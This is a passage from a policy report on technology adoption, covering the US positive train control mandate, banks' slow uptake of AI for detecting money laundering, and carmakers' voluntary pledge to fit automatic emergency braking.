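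Both houses of Congress had already passed bills requiring train control before the crash, the House in October 2007 and the Senate on 1 August 2008, six weeks before it. An earlier disaster had also shaped the debate. In January 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position and struck a parked train. A tank car broke open and released about 60 tons of chlorine, killing nine people and forcing about 5,400 residents to leave their homes for almost two weeks.

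Chatsworth probably made the bill's final passage quicker and more certain. The two houses still had to agree on a text, and several senators cited the crash when they did so on 1 October. The law covered main lines with regular passenger service, like the one at Chatsworth, and the largest railroads' busy freight lines that carry chemicals poisonous to inhale, like the one at Graniteville. Congress also added protection against wrongly set switches to the 1999 committee's list of core functions.

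The Act gave railroads until 31 December 2015 and did not let the FRA decide whether the benefits justified the costs. Roskind (2009) wrote in *Positive Train Control Systems Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the agency's economic study of the rule implementing the Act, that the costs "would far exceed the benefits" but that the law left the FRA no latitude. The table gives his main estimates over 20 years, using a 7 per cent discount rate, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits.

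| Cost | $ million | Safety benefit | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 5,479 | Fewer deaths | 176 |
| Trackside equipment | 2,415 | Fewer injuries | 133 |
| Locomotive equipment | 1,391 | Less property damage | 104 |
| Central offices and development | 263 | Other | 27 |
| Total | 9,548 | Total | 440 |

The costs are about 22 times the safety benefits, about 20 times with a 3 per cent discount rate, and about 14 times under Roskind's most favourable cost assumptions.

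### Why the railroads missed the deadline

The FRA called the timetable very aggressive. It published its rule in January 2010 and wanted each railroad's plan by April. According to GAO, railroads then had to design, make and install more than 20 major components, many of them new, and fit them to existing signals. They had to test whether one railroad's locomotives worked on another's track, and the FRA had to certify each system.

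The scope of the requirement was also in dispute. Progressive Railroading's *New Senate bill would reduce route miles requiring PTC installation* (2011) reports on a bill to shrink the mandate, which then covered about 73,000 miles. The bill's sponsor argued that railroads would no longer carry toxic chemicals on at least 10,000 of those miles by 2015. A railroad that expected Congress or the FRA to drop some lines had good reason to equip them last.

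As the deadline approached, freight railroads wrote to Congress that, well before the end of 2015, they would have to stop carrying the chemicals covered by the law. Some would have stopped all freight on the affected lines. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2018) notes that these chemicals include chlorine, which cities use to purify drinking water, and a common fertiliser. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions.

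The railroads' threat was hard to ignore because enforcing the deadline would have hurt their customers and the public. The companies also benefited from being late together. Congress could have made an example of a single late railroad, but with most of the industry behind, it had little choice except to extend the deadline.

Most of the installation came late. The system was working on 10,163 of the 57,848 required route miles (about 18 per cent) at the end of 2016 and on 45,933 miles (about 79 per cent) two years later, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). The department presented the increase as a sign of recent progress, and some of it may reflect pressure from officials, who met executives from all 41 affected railroads in early 2018. But much of the earlier work had gone into designing and testing equipment, which adds no miles until it is finished, so we cannot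 tell from the mileage figures how much of the increase was due to that pressure.

Passenger railroads were slower. At the end of 2017 they had the system on 24 per cent of their required miles, against 56 per cent for freight, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA* (2018). At a 2018 U.S. Senate hearing, the chairman cited a GAO finding that between 7 and 19 commuter railroads might not qualify for more time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the FRA announced that the system was running on every required mile.

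The delay had a price too. The NTSB counted 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018 that positive train control could have prevented.

### Costs and results since 2020

By 2018, the FRA's estimate of the cost of full installation had risen to about $14 billion. That is more than its 2009 central estimate for both installing the system and maintaining it for 20 years, calculated at the lower discount rate, though the two figures may not use the same method.

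GAO surveyed commuter railroads about the continuing cost of running train control. The 17 that gave complete estimates spent a median of about 4 per cent of their operating budgets on it in 2022, and 15 of them expected the cost to rise. Most found it hard to separate this spending from other maintenance. The public record of large freight railroads' spending on train control will soon be less detailed, because their economic regulator, the Surface Transportation Board, stopped requiring them to report it separately. The rule, *Updating Class I Rail Carrier Reporting Requirements* (2026), took effect in June 2026.

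The effect on safety is harder to measure. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR Safety Record Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that accidents caused by human error, which train control is meant to reduce, have fallen 41 per cent since 2005, and 19.7 per cent in the latest year. But accidents caused by faulty track, which train control was not designed to prevent, have fallen 53 per cent since 2005. Something else was making railroads safer over the same period, so the new system probably doesn't account for the whole drop in human-error accidents.

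*Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, a paper from a research institute at San José State University, credits positive train control with helping to reduce the most catastrophic accidents. This is the most plausible benefit, since a collision between trains can kill many people, but also the hardest to measure, because such crashes were rare before 2020. Better evidence may come from the railroads' quarterly reports to the FRA, which count the times the system intervened and probably prevented an accident. The FRA decided in 2024 to keep these reports quarterly (Federal Register, *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance*, 2024). The counts depend on the railroads' judgement of what would have happened, so they are useful mainly for following trends.

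### Outages and over-reliance

A train generally may not set out if its train control fails to start. In 2023 this happened to about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, and the FRA knew of eight wider outages that each affected several trains. These are small numbers for a national network, but one outage can strand passengers and hold up freight across a region.

An exception that let trains without working positive train control run under restrictions expired at the end of 2022. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed a narrower version for wide outages. Trains could run for 24 hours under speed limits, and after that only at restricted speed, slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see and never above 20 miles an hour. The stricter second stage was meant to push railroads and their suppliers to make repairs quickly.

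Unions worried that any flexibility would delay repairs. Freight railroads had the opposite complaint. *AAR ASLRRA Comment on PTC Systems NPRM* (2025), from the associations of large and small freight railroads, argues that a big freight network recovers from such slow running much less easily than a commuter line does. The FRA does not seem to have adopted the proposal, since the eCFR, the government's online copy of its rules, still contained the expired exception in July 2026.

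Railroads have had to ask permission case by case to run without train control. On 5 December 2025 the central computers failed at Brightline, a passenger railroad in Florida, and at the Florida East Coast Railway. Both applied that day to keep running without train control, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate*.

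Drivers may also come to trust the system too much. In September 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) described seven collisions since February 2024 in which crews appeared to have broken the restricted speed rule. At restricted speed, the system often enforces only the upper speed limit, and it does not detect standing rail cars or wrongly set switches. The FRA suspects that some crews treat the enforced limit as the safe speed, even on a curve or in the dark. This can't explain every case, because two of the seven trains were travelling at 27 and 30 miles an hour, well over the limit. But it is a drawback of automation that the 2009 estimates did not include.

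### Did compulsion work, and was it worth it?

Supporters of mandates can cite this history. The NTSB recommended train control for almost four decades, and the FRA encouraged it for fourteen years with money, pilot projects and a rule written to suit the industry. By then, railroads had a few thousand miles in service or under development, compared with more than 57,000 twelve years after the law. Railroads would probably have installed more train control even without the law, since BNSF and others were already expanding it, but the FRA described their plans as very slow.

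Critics can point out that, at a 3 per cent discount rate, Roskind's estimates come to about $880 million in costs a year against $45 million in safety benefits. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, a generous figure for 2009, the system would have to prevent three or four crashes as deadly as Chatsworth every year to cover its annual cost through lives saved alone. Counting injuries would lower that number, but Chatsworth was exceptional. The same money might have saved more lives at road crossings, where far more people die.

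The best reply to the critics is that past accidents are a poor guide to the worst that could happen. If the Graniteville chlorine leak had happened in the middle of a large city, it could have killed hundreds of people, a risk that an average of earlier accidents would miss. Congress is also entitled to spend more on preventing disasters than a cost-benefit study recommends. Still, a twenty-to-one gap between costs and benefits is very large, and the risk of rare disasters would have supported a narrower mandate, starting with the lines that carry chlorine through cities and the busiest commuter routes.

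Supporters also hoped that business benefits would close the gap. Roskind estimated that if the system helped railroads pace their trains and save 5 per cent of their fuel, it would be worth about $437 million a year. With better scheduling and freight moved from road to rail, the gains could match the costs within 20 to 25 years. But these gains needed extra investment, and he warned that the basic system might at first reduce the number of trains a line could carry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, railroads did not install the more capable version because of its cost and the deadlines. Although the deadline got the system built, it also helped to rule out the version most likely to pay for itself.

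One piece of evidence for the mandate is that BNSF has installed train control on 17,000 miles, more than the law requires, according to Progressive Railroading's *BNSF continues to make significant strides with safety*. Once a railroad has equipped its locomotives and central office, adding another line costs much less than equipping the first. The mandate may therefore have made further voluntary adoption worthwhile, although BNSF was already the keenest of the large railroads before 2008.

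The record therefore supports legal mandates as a way to get technology installed, but it doesn't show that train control was the right technology to require. Before 2008, the railroads were reluctant mostly because of costs that the FRA had measured and published.

The mandate relied on work done during the voluntary years. By the time Congress was debating the bill, the four largest American railroads had settled on one core technology from a single supplier, Wabtec, and had begun to make their versions compatible. Freight railroads later adopted the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System, which was named after BNSF's early system. Amtrak's system for the Northeast also became one of the three main designs. The FRA called back the committee that had drafted the 2005 standard to help with the new rule, and borrowed from that standard while writing a faster approval process. Without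 this groundwork, the railroads would have had to invent the technology under the deadline, which they missed by five years anyway.

The FRA first set standards for train control and electronically controlled brakes that did not require railroads to adopt either. By the government's own figures, the brakes cost nearly three times their benefits, while train control cost about twenty times its safety benefits. Yet only the train control requirement remains. The Department of Transportation had written the brake rule itself and could repeal it when the figures showed costs exceeding benefits, whereas Congress had written train control into law. Railroads could also install train control one line at a time, while the brakes required them to equip most of the cars in a shared fleet first.

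## Banks: artificial intelligence for detecting money laundering

American law requires banks to look for money laundering and report what they find, but lets them choose how to look. Most use software with fixed rules. In December 2018 five federal agencies encouraged them to try newer methods, including artificial intelligence, and offered assurances meant to make it safe for banks to run trials. Yet in a 2025 industry survey, fewer than one in five specialists reported having such a system in full use.

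### How a bank screens payments

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, a US bank must run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the law. Examiners from bank regulators, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), check the programmes.

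The software compares each customer's payments with a list of rules. One rule might raise an alert when somebody makes several cash deposits just under $10,000 in a week, because banks must report larger cash transactions and criminals split their deposits to avoid the reports. An analyst looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. If the investigator also finds the activity suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, normally within 30 days of detecting the facts, and must not tell the customer.

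Most alerts do not result in a suspicious activity report. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, reported in 2018 that a group of its members had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. One report can cover several alerts, so the share that led to a report was probably somewhat above 4 per cent. This is consistent with the false-alarm rate of 90 to 95 per cent that vendors and consultants usually give.

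Changing the thresholds doesn't solve the problem, because a restaurant that banks its takings every few days can look just like a launderer splitting deposits. A looser rule that spares the restaurant also misses some launderers, while a tighter one raises more alerts about restaurants.

### What a learning model changes

A learning model is trained on the bank's past alerts and what investigators decided about them. It scores each case by weighing many details together, such as the size and timing of payments, the countries involved and how the customer compares with similar businesses. The restaurant gets a low score if its deposits match those of other restaurants its size. A new shop whose deposits leave for foreign accounts within hours may get a high one, even if no single payment breaks a rule.

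Banks can use the scores to rank the alerts that their rules raise, so that analysts spend less time on the unlikely ones. To find launderers whom the rules miss, banks have to run the model over payments that no rule flagged as well. When Google launched a commercial detection product in 2023, its customer HSBC reported finding two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, with 60 per cent fewer alerts. Both companies had an interest in reporting good results, but the claim is plausible given how poorly the rules perform.

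The weak point is the training data, because banks seldom learn whether a report helped to catch anyone. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up a median of 4 per cent of their reports. Bank representatives told GAO that they wanted FinCEN to give them more tips on improving their reports. A model trained on investigators' decisions therefore learns to copy the investigators, including their blind spots.

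### What the agencies promised in 2018

On 3 December 2018, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration and FinCEN issued a joint statement encouraging banks "to consider, evaluate, and, where appropriate, responsibly implement" new approaches (quoted in Rusch's legal commentary, *FinCEN and Federal Financial Institution Supervisory Agencies Issue Joint Statement*). The Federal Reserve (2018) gave artificial intelligence as its example when it announced the statement.

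The agencies said that a failed pilot should not in itself bring criticism from examiners, and that a pilot that exposed gaps in a bank's existing programme would not necessarily lead to supervisory action. If a trial of artificial intelligence found suspicious activity that the old process had missed, the agencies would not automatically assume that the old process was deficient. They also said that banks would not face higher expectations for adopting new methods, and FinCEN offered to consider exemptions from its rules to make testing easier.

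The OCC explains that the agencies also promised not to penalise banks that kept an effective programme and chose not to innovate. This was fair to small banks, which may have neither the data nor the staff to build a model. It resembles the FDA's reassurance that nobody had to adopt continuous manufacturing. But it also meant that a bank with an acceptable old system could safely keep it.

In the adoption formula, the statement was meant to reduce L, the loss if a trial goes wrong, but did little to raise B, the bank's own benefit. Catching more launderers mostly helps the public. Congress has since acknowledged this in law by requiring FinCEN to consider that banks spend private money on compliance for a partly public benefit.

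### Trials and full use

Official surveys show that artificial intelligence is widely used in finance, but they are a poor guide to its use against money laundering. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, of which 75 per cent used artificial intelligence and 33 per cent used it to detect fraud. Firms rated fraud and money laundering together among the areas where it helped most. According to the trade publisher A-Team Insight, these were already among the most common uses of machine learning in an earlier Bank of England survey. The 2024 figures remain the latest, but a new survey is under way, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

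Broad definitions inflate some figures on banks' use of artificial intelligence. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, found in spring 2024 that most EU banks used the technology, but its *Special topic* counts regression analysis, a statistical method that long predates the current interest in the field. Banks used artificial intelligence mostly for customer profiling and support, and less against fraud and money laundering. EBA (2025), a factsheet, lists uses against money laundering that include checking a new customer's identity online, which a bank can automate without changing the system that monitors payments.

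Some surveys also count trials together with finished systems. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), produced with the Bank for International Settlements and other international bodies, found fraud detection at "pilot stage or beyond" in 57 per cent of firms. In that figure, a bank running one small experiment counts the same as one that has replaced its old software.

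Industry surveys give the clearest split between trials and full use. The software company SAS and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 850 members of a professional association of anti-money-laundering specialists in 2021 and again for a 2025 report. GRC World Forums gives the earlier adoption figures, and SAS's *Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI but adoption remains slow* gives the rest.

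| Answers from specialists | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence or machine learning in full use | 21% | 18% |
| Piloting it | 15% | 18% |
| Regulator encourages it | 66% | 51% |
| Regulator is apprehensive or cautious | 28% | 36% |
| Regulator is resistant to change | 6% | 13% |
| Main obstacle is budget | 39% | 34% |

With samples of this size, the drop from 21 to 18 per cent could easily be due to chance, but there was clearly no surge. In 2021, 57 per cent had deployed the technology or expected to within 12 to 18 months. If they had all done so, more than half would have been using it by the end of 2022. The respondents work all over the world, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the American statement. SAS also sells this kind of software, but that would have given it more reason to report a boom.

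A survey by the analyst firm Chartis found a similar level, with artificial intelligence fully operational in money-laundering monitoring at just over 20 per cent of banks, compared with one in three for fraud prevention. The banks are the same and the techniques are similar, but the incentives differ. A bank often loses its own money to fraud, and it learns quickly whether its model works because customers soon complain about payments they didn't make. With laundering, the bank doesn't usually lose its own money or get such quick feedback.

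### Examiners who kept their old expectations

Banks complained that agency leaders welcomed innovation while examiners kept checking thresholds and paperwork. Drug companies saw the same gap between the FDA's speeches and its reviewers' conduct. An examiner can ask why a rule triggers at $9,000 and read the bank's memo explaining it, but a score that combines a hundred details is harder to check that way.

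There is reasonable evidence that this happened. When FinCEN consulted the public in 2020 about making programmes more effective, commenters complained that examiners' expectations were unclear or inconsistent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that supervision had too often meant a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". He was arguing for deregulation, so he had reason to put it strongly, but this was still an unusual admission from the head of the department that oversees FinCEN. Specialists' opinion of their regulators also worsened between the two SAS surveys. Examiners may have little experience of the technology themselves, since only 27 per cent of the financial authorities in the Cambridge survey had piloted or deployed artificial intelligence in their own supervision of money-laundering controls.

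How much this mattered to adoption is less certain. When SAS asked about obstacles, the most common answer, at 37 per cent, was the lack of a regulatory imperative, meaning that no regulator required the technology. Budget came next, and 11 per cent named a shortage of skills. These answers and "other" add up to about 100 per cent, so respondents who mainly worried about examiners probably had to choose "other", which rose from 5 to 19 per cent. Fear of examiners may explain part of that rise, but the lack of a requirement seems to have held back more respondents.

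### The duty to validate models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC published guidance on the risks of relying on models, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance called for banks to have people who had not built a model check its reasoning, compare its results with what happened, and keep monitoring it. It was not binding, but examiners used it, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied on it heavily.

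A bank can check a model that predicts loan defaults against actual outcomes, because it eventually finds out who defaulted. Money launderers who are not caught are never identified as such in the data. To estimate what a detector misses, a bank has to investigate a sample of payments that raised no alert, which is slow and still depends on the investigators' judgement.

In 2021 the agencies issued a separate statement on how the guidance applied to systems for detecting money laundering, and asked for comments. Some respondents worried that examiners would expect banks to follow it anyway. FinCEN (2026), which was never a party to the guidance, later said it shared concerns that the approach could be overly burdensome and a poor fit for illicit finance.

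On 17 April 2026 the three bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks that depart from it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. These are large concessions, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes fixed, rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it from its definition of a model. Ordinary machine-learning models are still covered, as the consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that replaces simple rules with a machine-learning model can therefore move from a system the guidance doesn't cover to one it does. This is a mild form of Huber's complaint that new technology has to meet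 a burden of proof that existing technology doesn't.

The guidance does not cover generative artificial intelligence, which produces text, or systems that act on their own, because the regulators consider them too new. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on how banks use these technologies. For now, a bank that wants a language model to draft its reports has no checklist to satisfy and no published account of what examiners will accept.

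Validating models was a real burden, but it cannot explain why the use of artificial intelligence to detect money laundering lags behind its use to detect fraud, because the 2011 guidance applied to fraud models too. Some overseers also want more guidance of this kind. GAO has recommended that the National Credit Union Administration write detailed model guidance for credit unions, and in March 2026 it judged that the agency's new web page on artificial intelligence did not meet that need.

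### Running two systems at once

A careful bank keeps its existing rules running alongside a new model for a period so it can compare them. During that time, it pays for both systems and reviews the alerts from each.

Suppose a bank's rules raise 100,000 alerts a year, and each costs $30 to review. Replacing the rules with a model that raises only 40,000 would save $1.8 million a year. The model costs $2 million to build and validate. While the bank runs both systems, it also spends an extra $600,000 a year on reviews, because the rules miss half of the model's alerts. If this overlap lasts one year, the bank spends $2.6 million and earns it back within about 18 months of switching off the rules. If it never feels safe enough to switch them off, it pays the extra $600,000 every year and saves nothing.

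So the length of the overlap matters more than the overlap itself, and the 2018 statement left bank management to judge when a new approach was developed enough to replace the old one. The agencies named no test for this, and a manager who waits another year takes less personal risk than one who turns off a system that examiners have already accepted.

There is little direct evidence on this point. A third of SAS's respondents named budget as the main obstacle, but that budget covers data, staff and software as well as double running. The popularity of ranking alerts, which keeps the old rules in place, is at least consistent with a reluctance to turn them off.

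### When a better detector finds old failures

The remaining fear is specific to detection, where a new model can reveal what a bank previously missed. Suppose a bank tests a model on last year's payments and finds 300 suspicious accounts that its rules missed. It now has to investigate them and perhaps file hundreds of late reports. An examiner who reads the results can ask why the old system missed them and whether the same gap existed in earlier years. Regulators sometimes order a bank to review years of past payments, which the industry calls a lookback. The bank would have faced none of this without the test, and a better detector would cause it more trouble.

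The bank agencies' assurances in 2018 were weaker than the FDA's assurance to drug makers about data from sensor trials. The agencies said only that action would not "necessarily" follow and that they would not "automatically" find fault, and banks' lawyers will read those two adverbs closely. The agencies had good reason to be more guarded, because the payments that banks missed may be evidence of drug dealing or fraud, and a regulator can hardly promise to ignore them.

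According to the law firm Pillsbury, banks have long worried that using new tools could lead to enforcement. The priorities that specialists gave SAS also fit the theory. The largest group, 38 per cent, most wanted to reduce false alarms from existing systems, and only 23 per cent put detecting new risks with advanced models first. But a bank that did not fear its regulator might have the same priorities, because it bears the cost of false alarms.

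Recent penalties show that missed transactions can be very expensive, which gives banks a reason to fear finding them and an equally good reason to replace weak systems. In March 2026 FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million over failures that the consultancy Guidehouse describes as common in older monitoring programmes, and in August it fined UBS Financial Services a record $125 million. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes recent enforcement as focused on wilful misconduct, especially by repeat offenders, and UBS had paid an earlier penalty. A bank that tests a model in good faith and reports what it finds looks very different. If regulators did punish such a bank, though, outsiders might not notice, because the published order would describe the missed transactions and could leave out the trial that found them.

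The fear is therefore probably greater than the risk. It may still have deterred banks, since a small chance of a lookback costing tens of millions of dollars can outweigh the savings from a few thousand fewer alerts.

### The 2020 Act and the programme rules

Congress backed the agencies' policy in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. Its stated purposes include encouraging banks to adopt new technology to counter money laundering. The Act provided for innovation officers, an advisory subcommittee on technology, a conference on financial crime technology and a rule on how institutions should test new systems. It also required FinCEN to revise its rules so that banks direct more of their effort towards higher-risk customers.

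On 3 July 2024, FinCEN proposed rules requiring each institution to base its programme on a formal risk assessment, with board approval and oversight. The stated aims included innovation and flexibility, but many of the 86 public comments were critical. Commenters objected that the proposal would add costs without making programmes more effective or innovative, and that examiners might still penalise a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers. The risk of such penalties also mattered for artificial intelligence, because a model that ranks alerts saves money only if the bank may give the lowest-ranked ones less attention.

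In April 2026 FinCEN replaced that proposal with another, which separates establishing a programme, meaning designing it properly, from implementing it. Regulators could take serious action against a bank with a properly established programme only for significant or systemic failures to implement it. A bank regulator using authority delegated by FinCEN would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant supervisory action and consider its views. FinCEN also wrote that institutions which experiment responsibly with new technology would run no additional risk of serious action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies".

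This goes further than the 2018 statement because it would raise the threshold for punishment in a binding rule. It only partly answers the worry about examiners, since the notice requirement covers significant actions and not the routine comments that shape much of what compliance staff do. Much of the exposure problem also remains, because the assurance protects the use of a new tool, while banks fear what the tool may find. FinCEN's examples of a serious implementation failure include monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions", and a successful trial might reveal such a failure. A bank that ignored this warning would risk enforcement. A bank that finds a gap and promptly fixes it should be safer than before, but one that cannot afford to fix it may be worse off than if it had never looked.

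The text of the proposed rule neither requires nor mentions any particular technology, and the consultancy K2 Integrity lists the effective deployment of artificial intelligence among the reforms the proposal does not cover. In June 2026 two Republican members of Congress, including the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, urged FinCEN to adopt a final rule that would let institutions use artificial intelligence throughout their programmes (Ripon Advance, *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI*, 2026). Three of the bank regulators had joined FinCEN's proposal in April, and the Federal Reserve followed with its own in July. By late October, almost eight years after the joint statement, none of them had announced a final rule.

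### Did caution protect customers?

Some people think the slow pace was good. A model that wrongly marks someone as suspicious can lead a bank to close their account. Because the bank is not allowed to reveal that it has filed a report, the customer may never learn enough to object. If past investigators were too quick to suspect people who send money to certain countries, a model trained on their decisions will also flag those people too often. Congress named remittances and services for people with little access to banking as goals of national policy, alongside catching criminals.

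Banks' limited understanding of these systems gives the argument some weight. In the Bank of England's survey, 46 per cent of firms said that they only partly understood the artificial intelligence they used, largely because they had bought it from other companies. Outside suppliers provided 64 per cent of the systems in risk and compliance, one of the highest shares of any business area. In the Cambridge survey, 56 per cent of regulators named the opacity of models as a leading risk. Route Fifty's *AI use in financial services could add to bias risks, GAO warns* (2025) reports that congressional auditors found risks to privacy and fair lending, although lending decisions are a different use of the technology from detecting money laundering.

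Opaque systems can also fail to detect money laundering. The EBA warned in 2025 that careless use of compliance technology could help launderers, according to AMLP Forum. If a model gives a launderer's payments a low risk score and the bank closes low-scoring alerts unread, nobody will review those payments. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that compliance staff increasingly need to recognise when not to trust a machine's output.

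But the old rules are hard on customers too. For most of the 16 million alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, an analyst went through somebody's affairs and found no reason to report them. Customers can't see the thresholds in the old rules, just as they can't see inside a model. Delay also helps criminals. EBA's *Report on Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Risks* describes them already using artificial intelligence to automate schemes and hide where money came from.

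The protection does not seem to have been deliberate either, since specialists most often named budgets and the absence of a requirement as obstacles. The case for caution is strongest where a bank would let a bought system close accounts or dismiss alerts by itself, and much weaker where a model only decides which alert a person reads first. Few firms had let systems act alone, since only 2 per cent of the uses in the Bank of England's survey involved fully autonomous decisions.

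In September 2026 the five agencies made it somewhat easier for customers to contest a mistake. They clarified that a bank may discuss the underlying transactions with a customer, and may say that an account restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal whether it has filed a report. A bank can explain a model's alert this way only if its staff understand which transactions caused it.

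## Cars: the voluntary agreement on automatic emergency braking

Unlike most banks, carmakers accepted their regulators' invitation. In March 2016, 20 companies promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the new cars they made for the US market by the production year starting in September 2022, although no law required it. The share of new cars with the system rose from about 4 per cent in the 2015 model year to 94 per cent in the 2023 model year. Some carmakers were already fitting it before the agreement, so the agreement probably didn't cause the whole rise.

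### How the car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to monitor the road ahead. According to AAA (2024), the American motorists' association, an onboard computer processes the sensor data and brakes once the risk of a crash passes a set threshold. The system first warns the driver with a light and a sound. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it increases the braking force.

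The difficult part is deciding when the system should brake. On a dry road, a car braking hard stops in roughly 26 feet from 25 miles an hour, 100 feet from 50 and 340 feet from 90, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. At low speed the computer can wait until a crash is almost certain. To avoid a stationary car at 50 miles an hour, it has to start braking about a second and a half before impact, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. A system that brakes too readily startles its driver and may cause the car behind to run into it.

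### What the carmakers promised

In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, challenged the industry to make automatic emergency braking standard. Ten companies signed up that month and another ten the following March. The twenty companies, which included General Motors, Ford, Toyota, Honda, Volkswagen and Tesla, had more than 99 per cent of the US market.

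IIHS (2016) published the terms, under which automatic emergency braking would be standard on virtually all cars and light trucks with a loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds from September 2022, and on trucks of up to 10,000 pounds from September 2025. In practice, "virtually all" meant 95 per cent of a company's production, and cars with manual gearboxes got two extra years.

The performance standard came from tests that carmakers already knew. The warning had to meet two of the three requirements in the government's five-star safety ratings, and the braking had to earn at least an "advanced" grade from IIHS, which tested cars at 12 and 25 miles an hour. A system earned that grade if it took 10 miles an hour off the car's speed in either test, or 5 in both. So a car could pass by slowing from 25 to 15 before it hit the target, or by slowing from 12 to 2 and not braking at all in the faster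 test.

Each company reported its progress every year, and NHTSA posted the reports on a public website. NHTSA and IIHS also published tables showing each carmaker's progress, and the magazine Consumer Reports helped monitor the carmakers. The agreement had no interim targets, and a company that reached 95 per cent could stop reporting. Honda slipped from 96 to 93 per cent in 2022, which IIHS attributed to supply problems, and recovered the next year.

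NHTSA estimated that the agreement would make the system standard three years sooner than a rule could, because it thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a rule. It proposed a rule in 2023, adopted one in 2024 and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply, seven years after the agreement's main deadline. That gap overstates the agreement's advantage, because the 2024 rule requires far more, and a rule written in 2016 could have copied the agreement's modest standard and taken effect sooner. The agreement may also have delayed the rule, since NHTSA had less reason to hurry once nearly every carmaker had committed.

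### How fast the system spread

The best yearly figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) covers nine carmakers with about 80 per cent of the US market. The table gives the share of their new vehicles with automatic emergency braking and with four features the agreement did not cover.

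| Model year | Automatic emergency braking | Braking for pedestrians | Lane keeping | Adaptive cruise control | Blind spot warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 25.1% |
| 2016 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 31.8% |
| 2017 | 25.3% | 19.0% | 24.6% | 22.0% | 38.2% |
| 2018 | 39.0% | 30.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% | 43.8% |
| 2019 | 56.3% | 48.8% | 49.6% | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| 2020 | 71.4% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
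| 2021 | 80.0% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| 2022 | 85.0% | 81.2% | 75.2% | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| 2023 (to July) | 94.0% | 91.9% | 86.3% | 68.2% | 73.3% |

The carmakers decided which vehicles counted, and nobody checked how well each system performed. These figures also cover only new cars. Most cars on the road are older, so the share of all cars with the system is much lower.

Companies adopted automatic emergency braking at very different speeds. In 2017 the leaders were mostly luxury makers such as Tesla and Mercedes-Benz, though Toyota had already equipped 56 per cent of its fleet. By August 2020 ten companies had met the target, more than two years early. Others waited until close to the deadline, according to the yearly reports.

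| Share of light vehicles equipped, year to August | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56% | 92% | 97% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Ford | 2% | 65% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) | 6% | 10% | 14% | 43% | 96% | 96% (carried over) |
| General Motors | 20% | 29% | 47% | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Porsche | 0% | 38% | 55% | 59% | 70% | 96% |
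| Maserati | 30% | 69% | 48% | 72% | 71% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 99% |

All 20 had met the target for light vehicles by August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

### What it did to crashes

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It found that cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46 per cent for 2015 to 2017 models and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023 models.

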